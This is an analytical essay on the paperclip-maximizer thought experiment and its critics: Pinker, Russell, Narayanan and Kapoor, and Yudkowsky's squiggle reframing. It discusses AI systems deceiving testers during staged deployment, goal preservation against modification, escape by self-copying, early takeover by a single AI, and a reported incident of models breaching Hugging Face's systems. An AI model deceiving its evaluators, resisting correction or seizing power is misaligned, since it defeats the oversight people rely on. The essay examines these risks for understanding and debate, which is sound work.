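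A morally perfect AI might not spare humans. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. The AI would then have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best design for that. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI leaves the Milky Way for humans and animals and converts the rest of the accessible universe. Bentham's Bulldog instead holds that if killing us would be objectively good, then we should be killed. So this argument, if it succeeds, shows that a superintelligence would do what is right, but we would need a further view about what is right to conclude that people would survive.

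### Whether competition would weed out paperclips

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, predicts neither paperclips nor moral enlightenment. It accepts the paperclip maximizer as an illustration that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but objects to the example's unstated assumption that a trivial goal would remain stable however much the AI reflected on it.

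Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes something like this slide. It begins with the orthogonality thesis and correctly infers that a highly intelligent AI won't necessarily realize that making paperclips is dumb. It then turns "won't necessarily" into "won't" by restating this as a claim that an AI will use its intelligence to pursue its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless". Its next section does give a reason to expect stability, since it lists goal preservation among the common instrumental goals. Bostrom argued openly for goal preservation, with exceptions, in the same paper that set out the orthogonality thesis. The smuggling charge is therefore fair against someone who relies on the paperclip story alone, but not against him.

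The essay's positive argument is about selection among many AIs that improve themselves and compete with one another. The author expects the winners to be those whose goals lead naturally to more intelligence and more options. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that means can become ends. Resources, survival and greater capability start out as means to something else, but after enough competition the survivors want them for their own sake.

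A paperclip maximizer would enter this race with several handicaps:

- It has to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of a more advanced physics, the difficulty that Taylor raised.
- It has to go on treating paperclips as its final goal after finding out that the goal was an accident of training.
- It has to turn down changes to its own motives that would make it more competitive, and hold off rivals that have no such scruples.

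*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, another essay from the same circle of websites, makes a simpler version of the argument. Making useless paperclips uses up resources, so an AI that doesn't make them will eventually displace one that does. The essay compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but once a puff of wind knocks it over, it won't stand up again by itself.

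The standard reply is again the earlier point about curiosity, that a paperclip maximizer can do research during the race and make paperclips later. The April essay concedes this but says it doesn't settle which kinds of motivation would last under selection.

Even if guarding its goal slows an AI's growth, the difference might take a long time to matter. In an invented example, two AIs start with equal resources. One grows by 10% a year, and the other, which puts a little effort into guarding its definition of a paperclip, grows by 9.9%. The faster one is less than 10% larger after a century and takes about 2,500 years to become ten times as large. A bigger difference in growth rates would shorten this considerably, but the essay doesn't estimate the difference, and the argument depends on it.

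The author's evidence that goals change as minds grow comes mainly from humans. Evolution gave people drives for food, status and exploration, and they went on to build particle colliders, visit Antarctica and pursue chess to the point of ruining their lives. The author concludes that intelligence widens goals as well as helping to achieve them. This evidence is suggestive, but the author admits that people also remain keenly interested in food and flirting. Human drives were also varied from the start, so their spread into new activities is a poor guide to what would happen to a single clear-cut goal.

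A change in a person's view of the world sometimes changes what they value, but not always. One commenter observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics. Another replied that gaining or losing a belief in God can change what someone lives for.

Competition also may not favour intelligence. A commenter pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever. If simple programs could copy themselves using almost no resources, vast numbers of them might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with humans to control the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. Even if that is right about ants, thinking uses energy, and once there is nothing new to discover, the winner might be the mind that can do the job with the least energy.

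### Early victory by a single AI

Selection only works if there is competition, and a paperclip maximizer might eliminate its competitors. If it wins once, early, and prevents any rival from appearing, its trivial goal doesn't have to survive an endless contest. The April essay calls this possibility the real crux and accepts that it could happen.

The essay answers that such an AI would always need a great deal of intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. The author thinks the scenario is contradictory because it requires an AI reflective enough to conquer the world but too oblivious to notice that its goal is left over from training.

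There is no contradiction in a dominant AI knowing exactly where its goal came from and still wanting paperclips. Parents who learn that their love for their children came from evolution don't usually love them any less. The need to stay intelligent doesn't create a contradiction either, because the AI could value intelligence as a means to making paperclips. Bostrom says that an agent like this, with nearly unlimited goals and in a position where it might become the first superintelligence, would value better thinking very highly as a means.

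The author argues more convincingly that real neural networks are messy and may be unable to protect their goals as perfectly as an idealized agent would. Every repair or new copy gives the goal another chance to change. But without rivals, no competition would push those changes towards greater intelligence, and the goal could change in any direction or hardly at all.

To the author's credit, the essay names five observations that would count against its view:

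1. Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their understanding of the world changes radically.
2. AIs that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general pursuit of more options.
3. In complex environments, agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals.
4. Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AIs.
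5. A single dominant AI locks in a trivial goal before competition has any effect.

Researchers could look for the first four now, at least on a small scale, although one reader who found the essay plausible struggled to turn it into a claim concrete enough to bet on. The fifth would come too late to be useful. The item about training targets also confuses whether an AI acquires the goal its developers intended with whether it keeps the goal it has. An AI might pick up an accidental goal instead of the intended one and keep it indefinitely. It would then fail the essay's test but still behave as the paperclip story requires.

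### Where a changing goal could end up

Häggström, drawing on a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis applies to where goals settle, the point could settle almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it can settle in only one place. There might also be a moderate number of places where it could settle, and developers would then need to give the AI an initial goal that would drift to one of the good ones.

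The April essay predicts that a superintelligence's goals would settle on the pursuit of intelligence itself, and its author acknowledges that such a system might be completely indifferent to whether people survive. The author doubts that a universe full of richer minds would be worthless just because humans had no central place in it. That is a serious question about value, but the class forecast could still be right, because people whose planet had become a computer would be no better off than people whose planet had become paperclips.

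The same pressures would act on good goals. Human welfare is a far more complicated goal than paperclips, so it would take more memory to store and be harder to restate in terms of an unfamiliar physics. If competition removes every goal except the pursuit of intelligence, it will also remove kindness from an AI whose developers had managed to instil it. Some of the essay's readers replied that they already believed something close to this. One of their main reasons for expecting alignment to be hard is that it is difficult to keep a goal intact as an AI gets smarter.

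Ben's probability of 0.5 for persistence may therefore be too low. He estimated the chance that an AI keeps its original worthless goal, but the forecast requires only that it ends up with some worthless goal. If half of such AIs lose the original goal, and four-fifths of those drift to another that is just as bad for people, the probability for this step is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9, the same as Ana's. Ben's overall estimate then rises from 0.0015 to 0.0027, which is still very low because he still thinks that worthless goals seldom arise and that developers would usually catch them.

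## Critics who treat the story as a forecast

Several prominent critics of the paperclip story share Ben's confidence in the people who build AI, but they present their reasons for it as a refutation of the story. Whether they have refuted it depends on whether the story is read as an illustration or as a prediction.

### Pinker on artificial stupidity

The best-known attack comes from Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he lists scenarios in which an AI follows a request so literally that it causes a disaster. It floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make people happy, or turns the reachable universe into paperclips. Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge of everything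 without testing it. They also assume that an AI able to transmute elements couldn't work out what people meant by a simple request.

Pinker repeats the argument almost word for word in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He adds in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* that a system obsessed with paperclips and oblivious to everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically advanced society would invent one and give it power.

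The charge of stupidity is about the concept of intelligence, while the remark about sophisticated societies is about engineering practice. Pinker could be wrong about one and right about the other. In steps, the conceptual argument is:

1. Intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, and to work out what a speaker means.
2. The AI in the story pursues one goal, ignores all others and takes a request absurdly literally.
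3. So the AI in the story isn't intelligent, let alone superintelligent.

If this argument is sound, such an AI can't exist. The possibility reading is then false, and so are the other readings, because they assume that someone could build one.

But Pinker's own views make it hard for him to use the argument. In the same Popular Science article, he defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal, and says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". He went further in Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a debate with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, where he described the orthogonality thesis as a fancy name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. Anyone who accepts that distinction has no grounds for thinking that intelligence will supply a sensible range of goals. An intelligent agent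 with several goals does need to be good at balancing them. A paperclip maximizer also has to balance things, such as steel against electricity and speed against secrecy, but human welfare isn't one of them.

The word "oblivious" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the AI doesn't know that people object to becoming paperclips, or that it knows and doesn't care. An AI that didn't know this would indeed be stupid, and it would probably misjudge too much else to become powerful. But an AI that knew and didn't care could still be capable, just as a con artist understands that his victim wants to keep her savings and uses that understanding to take them.

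Telling the AI to make paperclips in the way its owner means may not solve the problem. Developers have to give the AI its goal, including any goal of doing what people mean, while they are still building it, and at that stage it may not be clever enough to understand the instruction. Later it will see exactly what they got wrong, but it will have no reason to correct the mistake unless they had already made it care about what they meant.

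This reply defeats the claim that a superintelligence would automatically do as people wish. It is less useful for a forecast, because it assumes that programmers write a goal into a simple AI that later becomes brilliant. Companies, by contrast, first train language models on a vast amount of text, which teaches the models a great deal about what people mean, and then train them to follow instructions. Having that understanding first should make the right goal easier to instil, though it doesn't guarantee success.

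### One goal or many

Pinker also objects that engineers never give a machine just one goal. A car has to get from A to B, but it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. In the debate, Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". However many goals an AI has, he said, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether the ranking matches what humans want. A list of a thousand goals will still leave out things that nobody thought to mention, such as the colour of the sky. Plenty of people would be upset if an AI turned it orange with pink stripes.

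An invented example shows what can happen to the things that developers leave out. An AI has 100 units of resources to divide among paperclips, hospitals and clean rivers. If it cares only about paperclips, it spends all 100 on them. Its developers then add hospitals, and score each plan by

√p + √h

where p and h are the amounts that go to paperclips and hospitals. The best plan is now to spend 50 units on each, for a score of about 14.1. Rivers still get nothing, because every unit that went to them would lower the score. Adding a second goal rescued the hospitals but did nothing for the rivers. Russell said that optimizers typically push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme value like this.

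Pinker's car example supports Russell more than Pinker intended. Most American cars didn't have catalytic converters until the mid-1970s, after decades of smog, because for most of that time designers weren't trying to achieve clean exhaust. But people did notice the smog and change the design, which supports Pinker. An omission matters much less if people can correct it, so a lot depends on whether a powerful AI would leave them the time and the means to do so.

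Pinker's better reply was that developers needn't build AIs that rank futures and could instead build tools that solve particular problems. Russell doesn't think the ranking approach is inevitable either. He calls it the standard model of AI and wants to replace it with AIs designed to be uncertain about what people want. He admits that this alternative has problems too, because people's preferences can change and an AI might exploit that. Russell therefore wins the argument about one goal or many, which concerns the conditional reading, but only for AIs that rank futures, which both men think people shouldn't build.

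### What engineers would do

Pinker's claim about engineering practice goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody builds complex technology to achieve one thing regardless of the consequences.
2. Engineers test a machine before they give it control of anything important, and they fix the faults they find.
3. So nobody will build an AI that would destroy the world to make paperclips and then put it in charge.

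In January 2019, the blog Why Evolution Is True published an email in which Pinker argued that no one would ever build a machine whose only goal was making paperclips, because people don't want to become paperclips. He added that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard.

This is a good reason to reject the literal forecast but a much weaker reason to reject the class forecast, because an AI could acquire some other worthless goal without anybody intending it. Russell complained in the debate that Pinker was attacking straw men. He said the paperclip story was a thought experiment illustrating a point, and that Bostrom didn't consider it one of the more likely ways for humanity to end.

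The claim about testing is more important, because tests could catch accidental goals as well as intended ones. Pinker supports it with the history of accident prevention. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed rules and designs. He complains that people who warn about AI write as if none of this had happened.

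The complaint is fair, and the method has an impressive record. But it only works if there are accidents to learn from and people survive them. Unlike a car, an AI could also know that it is being tested. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI behaves well until the tests are over. Russell doubted that tests could provide much confidence even without deception. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an arithmetic flaw that produced some wrong answers. Testing a superintelligence would be far harder, because you would have to simulate the world and all the ways the AI could use it.

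In the 2019 email, Pinker accused Russell of a "two-step" that he thinks is common among people who sow fear about AI. They imagine an outlandish technology without the obvious safeguards, then announce that it needs safeguards. The accusation is fair if the safeguards are obvious, but Russell thinks nobody yet knows how to specify what humans want. He compared the warnings to a nuclear engineer asking what would happen if the molten sodium in a proposed reactor's pipes came into contact with the water on the turbine side. The engineer asks this to get the design changed, not to forecast an explosion.

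When Russell did make a forecast, it was close to Pinker's. He didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He thought there would probably be early warnings, and that people would then either work out how to make AI safe or restrict it severely. So in 2020 Russell, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about misaligned AI, defended the conditional reading but didn't expect the catastrophe to happen.

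That helps explain a quarrel about whose side Russell is on. Pinker had listed him among experts who dismiss the threat. Torres, a writer on existential risk, objected in Salon that Russell does worry about poorly designed AI. Pinker answered that the article in question also mentioned reasons for optimism and listed five ways to manage the risks. Both descriptions of Russell are accurate, because you can think that a disaster is unlikely and that it's unlikely only because people will work hard to prevent it.

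Modern capitalism may be a counterexample to Pinker's claim that sophisticated societies don't empower single-minded systems. According to Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that the imagined superintelligence sounds a lot like capitalism, which pursues money as relentlessly as the AI pursues paperclips. Chiang meant this as a criticism of people who fear AI, since he thinks runaway capitalism is the real danger.

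Russell supported the fear with a similar comparison, which he credited to Danny Hillis. In it, the fossil-fuel industry behaves like an AI with a badly designed objective, something like future profits, and has outwitted the rest of the human race. Pinker's explanation was simpler. He said that people like energy, and fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it. He has a point, and oil companies also answer to customers and courts, which a paperclip maximizer wouldn't. The comparison still makes it harder to believe that sophisticated societies never give great power to anything with a narrow aim.

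### Power and survival

Pinker also objects to stories in which AIs want to take over. He argues that humans dominate other animals partly because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them the motives to do it. Engineers design AIs, so an AI needn't have those motives. In the debate he pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings an intruder to protect the colony.

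This objection threatens at most the conditional reading, but the paperclip maximizer wants power and survival only as means to making paperclips. The iPhone has no plans, so it can't have a reason to protect itself. The bee is a better example, but it illustrates instrumental convergence quite well. It gives up its life when that helps the colony, just as Bostrom's AI would accept deletion if a copy could carry on making paperclips.

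Pinker makes a stronger argument when he asks how an AI that wanted power would get it. Without human cooperation, he says, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". In Popular Science he quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs itself a faster chip but then needs a factory, materials from all over the world and a great deal of energy to make it. In the debate, Pinker added that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee every way an AI could fail, it is also too complicated for the AI to foresee how all its plans will turn out.

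These are good arguments against stories in which the AI wins instantly and flawlessly. But an AI wouldn't need to foresee everything, only to plan better than its opponents, and people might be glad to build factories for an AI that seemed useful.

### Killer gerbils

Some people think that even a minute chance of human extinction deserves a lot of attention because so much is at stake. Pinker answers that this reasoning would justify spending any amount to prevent any disaster that isn't logically impossible, such as the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. This is a strong objection to anyone who bases a policy on the possibility reading alone.

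Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed billions of killer gerbils, you would want to ask whether that was a good idea. Spending on AI makes superintelligence a more serious prospect than killer gerbils, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would have bad goals.

Torres, in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, denies that the chance of extinction is minute. An informal survey of experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute produced a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. Pinker regards such figures as measures of the forecasters' own confidence, which their biases tend to inflate. Torres points out that other biases lead people to underestimate the risk. For instance, people can never find a catastrophe in their past that wiped out humanity, because no one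 would have survived it.

The 19% figure is weak evidence because there are biases on both sides, and it covers extinction from any cause, not just AI. Torres doesn't need a precise figure, though, because the critique is only a case for devoting modest resources to investigating such risks.

### Staged deployment

Pinker relies heavily on the good sense of engineers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more detailed argument, based on how organizations adopt new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do it. They discuss the paperclip maximizer by name and think it depends on dubious assumptions about deployment. Their argument is roughly this:

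1. Before an organization lets an AI make consequential decisions, the AI has to perform reliably where less is at stake.
2. An AI that takes commands too literally or lacks common sense will fail those earlier tests.
3. When it fails, people will shut it down and redesign it.
4. So an AI like this will never control anything important enough to cause a catastrophe.

Their example is a robot whose owner sends it to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the request literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone considered putting it in charge of a factory.

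The argument refutes the literal forecast and counts heavily against one version of the class forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor use "misalignment" to mean roughly outer misalignment. An AI with this problem and no reason to hide it would probably take small errands as literally as large ones, so people would notice early.

Self-driving cars are a good example of the process. Developers have improved them in stages for over two decades, because safety limited how far they could scale up at each stage. The companies with worse safety practices did worse commercially. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo prospered. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures.

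One of the essay's less reassuring examples is a tool that the software company Epic developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't spotted the sepsis yet. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to explain why organizations are slow to adopt AI where safety matters. The example also shows that a system can pass its early tests and still fail when people depend on it.

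They concede that social media has been an exception to the pattern. Companies arguably neglected safety when they deployed their recommendation algorithms, and market forces didn't correct this, partly because it's very hard to prove what harm an algorithm has caused. Staged deployment works best when failures appear quickly and are easy to trace, as in a car crash.

Staging also governs only the powers that people choose to give an AI, so it doesn't cover an AI that escapes and copies itself onto other computers. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this danger and recommend the same defences against it as against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity and stronger protection for critical infrastructure.

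### AIs that pass the tests on purpose

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the treacherous turn under the name deceptive alignment, and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. People who expect superintelligence see the problem as a ticking time bomb, since a superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any attempt to discover its actual goals. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an important engineering problem, which developers can address by examining the inside of an AI, using other AIs to detect deception, and maintaining further defences in case these checks miss something.

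The argument for staging is much weaker if some AIs are good at deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous AI must pass through five stages, and that each catches 80% of the dangerous AIs that reach it. If the stages are independent, the proportion that passes all five is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in 3,100. Now suppose that 10% of dangerous AIs can deceive the testers every time. At least 10% will then get through, however many stages the developers add. Ben put the chance of missing a worthless goal at 0.1, so even near-perfect testing of honest AIs wouldn't let him go any lower unless he thought skilled deceivers were rarer than this.

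How common deceptive AIs will be depends on whether detection improves as fast as deception. Narayanan and Kapoor think that defenders have several advantages, though they add that the usefulness of looking inside an AI depends on its design and the available research methods. The magazine Prospect contrasts their view with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who says that people are catching AIs in what look like blatant lies. Both sides can use this evidence, since the AIs apparently lied and people caught them. Nobody can count the lies that went unnoticed.

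Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about detection because they don't expect AIs to become meaningfully more capable than humans who have AI to help them. They predict, for example, that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI that tried to fool its testers would face opponents roughly as capable as itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather stop capable AIs from gaining power than rely on making powerful AIs want the right things. Someone who expects AIs to outclass their testers has little reason to expect detection to keep up.

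### A speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they use an asteroid to explain what they mean by "speculative." In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, the real chance was either 0% or 100%, because the asteroid was already on course to hit or to miss. The 2% reflected uncertainty in the measurements, which further measurements resolved.

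They contrast this with an analyst who estimates a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade. The analyst says 10% mostly because nobody can know how the future will unfold, and more observations probably won't settle the matter. They call a risk speculative when we don't know whether the true risk is zero but might be able to find out.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody yet knows whether the assumptions behind a "paperclip maximizer scenario" hold for the AIs that people are building, and that research could help settle the question. Those assumptions are bridging premises, which are needed to get from what could exist to what is likely. The risk can still be worth studying while they are uncertain, just as astronomers were right to keep measuring the asteroid YR4.

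The comparison with an asteroid is limited, though, because the risk from AI depends on what developers decide to build. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some designs are more prone to misalignment, especially ones that use reinforcement learning to pursue a single objective over a long period. They expect such AIs to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. But if they are wrong, the risk could be zero for one design and substantial for another, and companies could switch to the dangerous one after researchers had declared the first one safe. Astronomers also knew what to measure, while it's less clear what would prove that an AI poses no risk, since one that behaves well might be safe or might be waiting for a chance to act differently.

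oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That could explain its success, but it isn't a reason to think that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

### Their position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. The 2025 essay had predicted that this automation would probably increase gradually, without a single moment at which AI began to improve itself. The three now plan to test regularly whether AIs can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of their effects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AIs produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between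 AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks where success is easy to check.

They still think that human and organizational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They want many defences against AI risks, not just alignment, and say that resilience, the most neglected defence, must become central. The 2025 essay describes resilience as preparing now to cope with unexpected developments.

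Some of these preparations make sense whoever is right about the class forecast. Secure computer systems help against both criminals who use AI and an AI with a worthless goal. But the 2025 essay concedes that this isn't true of every measure. For example, making powerful AI widely available would stop a few companies from controlling it, but could also help unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence if one is possible.

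Organizations change slowly, which is a good reason to expect companies to take their time before giving AIs important jobs. But this does little to restrain an AI that takes what it needs for its goal without anyone's approval. For that danger, Kapoor and colleagues' argument depends on the defences being strong.

### A contradiction and a complaint about evidence

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026), written with Nobel Suhendra, revives the conceptual argument and applies it to language models. Archer and Suhendra see a contradiction in the idea of an all-powerful general intelligence that can't recognize when carrying out a command literally has become absurd. A chess engine doesn't need to consider whether winning is worthwhile, because its world is closed and its goal is fixed. But to cope with the real world, they argue, an AI would have to step back and question its plans when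 events frustrate them.

This resembles Müller and Cannon's argument, and Häggström's reply applies again, since a paperclip maximizer could question all its plans and still judge them by how many paperclips they would produce. Archer and Suhendra add an explanation of incidents such as the one in which OpenAI's models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They think the models had reached the limits of their generality rather than gone rogue. Even if that's right, an AI that can break into a company's computers but can't ask whether it should is dangerous, even if it isn't a general intelligence. The argument might show that such an AI isn't a true superintelligence, but it gives no reason to expect that developers won't build such an AI.

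Ben Garfinkel is more concerned with the quality of the evidence. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he doubts that toy thought experiments should count as strong evidence of AI risk. He also thinks most of the classic arguments rely on fuzzy concepts, such as optimisation power and general intelligence, and often involve massive jumps in a single system's abilities.

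Garfinkel's objection applies even if nobody predicted paperclips. He found some newer arguments plausible, but fragile and hard to evaluate because nobody had yet set them out at length. He also noted that very few sceptical experts had gone through the arguments point by point.

### Misreadings and real challenges

The table separates objections that mistake the purpose of the example from those that challenge something the case for risk needs.

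| Objection | Reading it bears on | Misreading or challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| A single-minded AI would be stupid | Possibility | Misreading: the AI can understand people without caring about them |
| Nobody would order unlimited paperclips | Literal forecast | Correct, but a misreading if the target is the story, since the order is only an illustration |
| Intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power | Conditional | Misreading: the AI wants power only as a means |
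| Tests and staged deployment would expose a bad goal | Literal and class forecasts | Challenge to the premise that nobody would notice in time |
| Defenders can keep up with deceptive AIs | Class forecast | Challenge to the same premise |
| An AI couldn't gain enough power to cause a catastrophe | Class forecast | Challenge to the premise that it could act on its goal |
| Thought experiments are weak evidence | Class forecast | Challenge to the support for every premise |

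Pinker makes objections of both kinds. Defenders can answer his remarks about stupidity and the Cuisinart by explaining that the paperclips were only an example, but that doesn't answer his claim that engineers would find a bad goal in time, or Narayanan and Kapoor's more careful version of it. These critics say much more about whether people would catch a bad goal than about how often training would produce one. To answer them, defenders need evidence about how real AIs behave under testing and how well people can detect deception.

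## The change from paperclips to molecular squiggles

Pinker finds it absurd that anyone would order a superintelligence to make unlimited paperclips. Yudkowsky agrees, and says the story was never meant to include such an order. In his version, the developers want something sensible, but training goes wrong and the AI ends up with a goal that nobody intended. Editors on LessWrong later renamed the AI "squiggle maximizer" to make this harder to misunderstand.

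### What Yudkowsky objected to

Yudkowsky made his complaint on Twitter on 27 October 2022. In the exchange that followed, he called the familiar version "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and its lesson "false and not valuable". This startled a LessWrong user who had seen that version in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in Robert Miles's videos about an AI that collects stamps, and on the popular blog Wait But Why. Another user asked why Yudkowsky, who had a well-read blog, had waited a decade and then explained himself in an unclear tweet.

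He had already objected in December 2018, when he tweeted that the story was about an "utter alignment failure" that leaves a superintelligence with a seemingly random utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome for the world). Under that function, tiny molecular structures that look like paperclips happen to score highest per gram. A page on the reference site Arbital also says the press distorted the idea into a story about an AI that runs a paperclip factory.

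In a passage quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky guesses at how such a goal might arise. In his scenario, a company is training a research AI, perhaps to obey orders safely. Nobody can easily read its preferences, because it consists of neural networks that partly modify themselves. It misbehaves several times, and the developers patch each fault. Then it seems to have learned to behave, but only because it now understands people well enough to predict what they will reward and what they don't want to hear. The developers make it more powerful. They catch six of its attempts to hide its thinking and miss the seventh. Somebody wants to slow down, but somebody else points out that China and Russia have both stolen a six-month-old version of the code. The AI's final goal develops from something as obscure as a counter on a computer chip that recorded its rewards.

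This story describes how a real project might fail, and it includes several of the bridging premises that a forecast needs. A bad goal arises, gets past the tests and survives as the AI improves. Yudkowsky offers it as a rough guess, and the person who quoted it said both of them would consider an ending with actual paperclip shapes very improbable.

### The wiki changes the name

According to the revision history on the Alignment Forum, Raymond Arnold replaced "Paperclip" with "Squiggle" in the wiki definition and added a historical note in the same edit. According to the note, many people thought the AI had been told to manufacture paperclips, whereas the intended lesson was about inner misalignment. Arnold first presented this intended lesson as a fact about the original story. The next edit changed the wording to "Yudkowsky has since stated", which is more accurate because the evidence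 is what Yudkowsky said later.

The renaming happened by 5 April 2023, the date the Alignment Forum page gives for a later edit by Ryan Greenblatt. A bibliography's record of the LessWrong entry, labelled 2022, still has the old name. Arnold's note closely follows Yudkowsky's complaint of October 2022, so the renaming most likely happened that winter or early the following spring.

The edits were inconsistent. In the renamed Alignment Forum entry, the AI's goal is to maximize the number of molecular squiggles in its collection, but a few lines later it is accumulating paperclips. The entry concludes that developers would have to program a safe AI with human values or with the ability to infer them. That sounds like advice about specifying the right goal, with little about how training could fail to instil the goal developers chose.

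Greenblatt's edit made the entry more cautious. The entry had claimed that any future artificial general intelligence would destroy us unless it had something close to human values. Greenblatt limited this claim to an AI with full power over everything it could ever reach, and replaced "destroy us" with destroying most of the future's potential. A comment explaining the changes adds that the range of acceptable values is small among all possible minds, but not that small compared with the range of values among evolved creatures, or among humans. If AIs that learn from human data end up somewhere in the human range, they are much more likely to have an acceptable goal than the old wording suggested.

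### Why the objects would be tiny

Yudkowsky expects small objects because a great many goals amount to scoring one point for each thing of some kind. An AI with a limited amount of matter gets the most points by making each thing as small as it can be and still count. People economize in a similar way when they buy cookies that cost a dollar, not a hundred thousand dollars, to have money left for other pleasures.

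An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram, so a kilogram of steel makes about a thousand. If anything with the right shape counts toward the AI's goal, and a thousand iron atoms are enough to form that shape, a kilogram of iron would make about 10²² paperclips. An AI that made ordinary paperclips would then be wasting almost all its metal.

More generally, if the AI has a mass M of material, makes objects of mass m, and values each one at v(m), its total score is

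(M/m) · v(m)

If an AI has a total mass M to turn into objects of mass m, each worth v(m), the best size is the one with the highest value per gram, v(m)/m. If every object above some minimum size counts equally, the minimum size is best. But if an object's value rises with the square of its mass, the total value is M · m, and the AI should make one object out of all the material. An AI that wanted every object to be different wouldn't fill space with copies. So the prediction of tiny, identical things depends on the AI having a goal that scores each object separately and adds up the scores.

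LessWrong's copy of the Arbital definition describes a goal of this kind, in which the AI's score is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. This AI would score higher by making its paperclips durable as well as small. Neither the definition nor the wiki entry explains why a real AI would have such a goal.

### Ngo's argument from compression

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to supply the explanation in July 2024, in a post called *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment*. Ngo was putting Yudkowsky's ideas into terms that made sense to him, and didn't promise that the argument was right or that Yudkowsky would accept it. It goes like this:

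1. As an AI becomes more intelligent, it has to compress its representations of the world.
2. The simplest goals are ones that add up scores for many separate parts of the world and apply over a very wide area.
3. As AIs become more intelligent, their goals will therefore tend to become simpler, until they resemble squiggle maximization.

Ngo thinks of intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a photograph can remember "cat" and a few details instead of the colour of every pixel. Scientific laws compress observations in the same way. Ngo thinks any method of making an AI intelligent will have to produce this kind of compression, whether during the AI's first round of training or while it reasons through a problem.

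In the second premise, a goal is decomposable if you can score each part of the world separately and add up the scores. You can count squiggles this way, but you can't judge a novel this way, because the quality of the last chapter depends on the others. Ngo thinks decomposable goals are simpler because the AI doesn't have to keep track of how the parts affect one another.

Wide goals can also be simpler than narrow ones. "Make as many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room, including whether the doorway counts, whereas physics sets the boundary of "everywhere I could ever reach." The post originally used goals with no limit, until Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions break the usual rules of rational choice.

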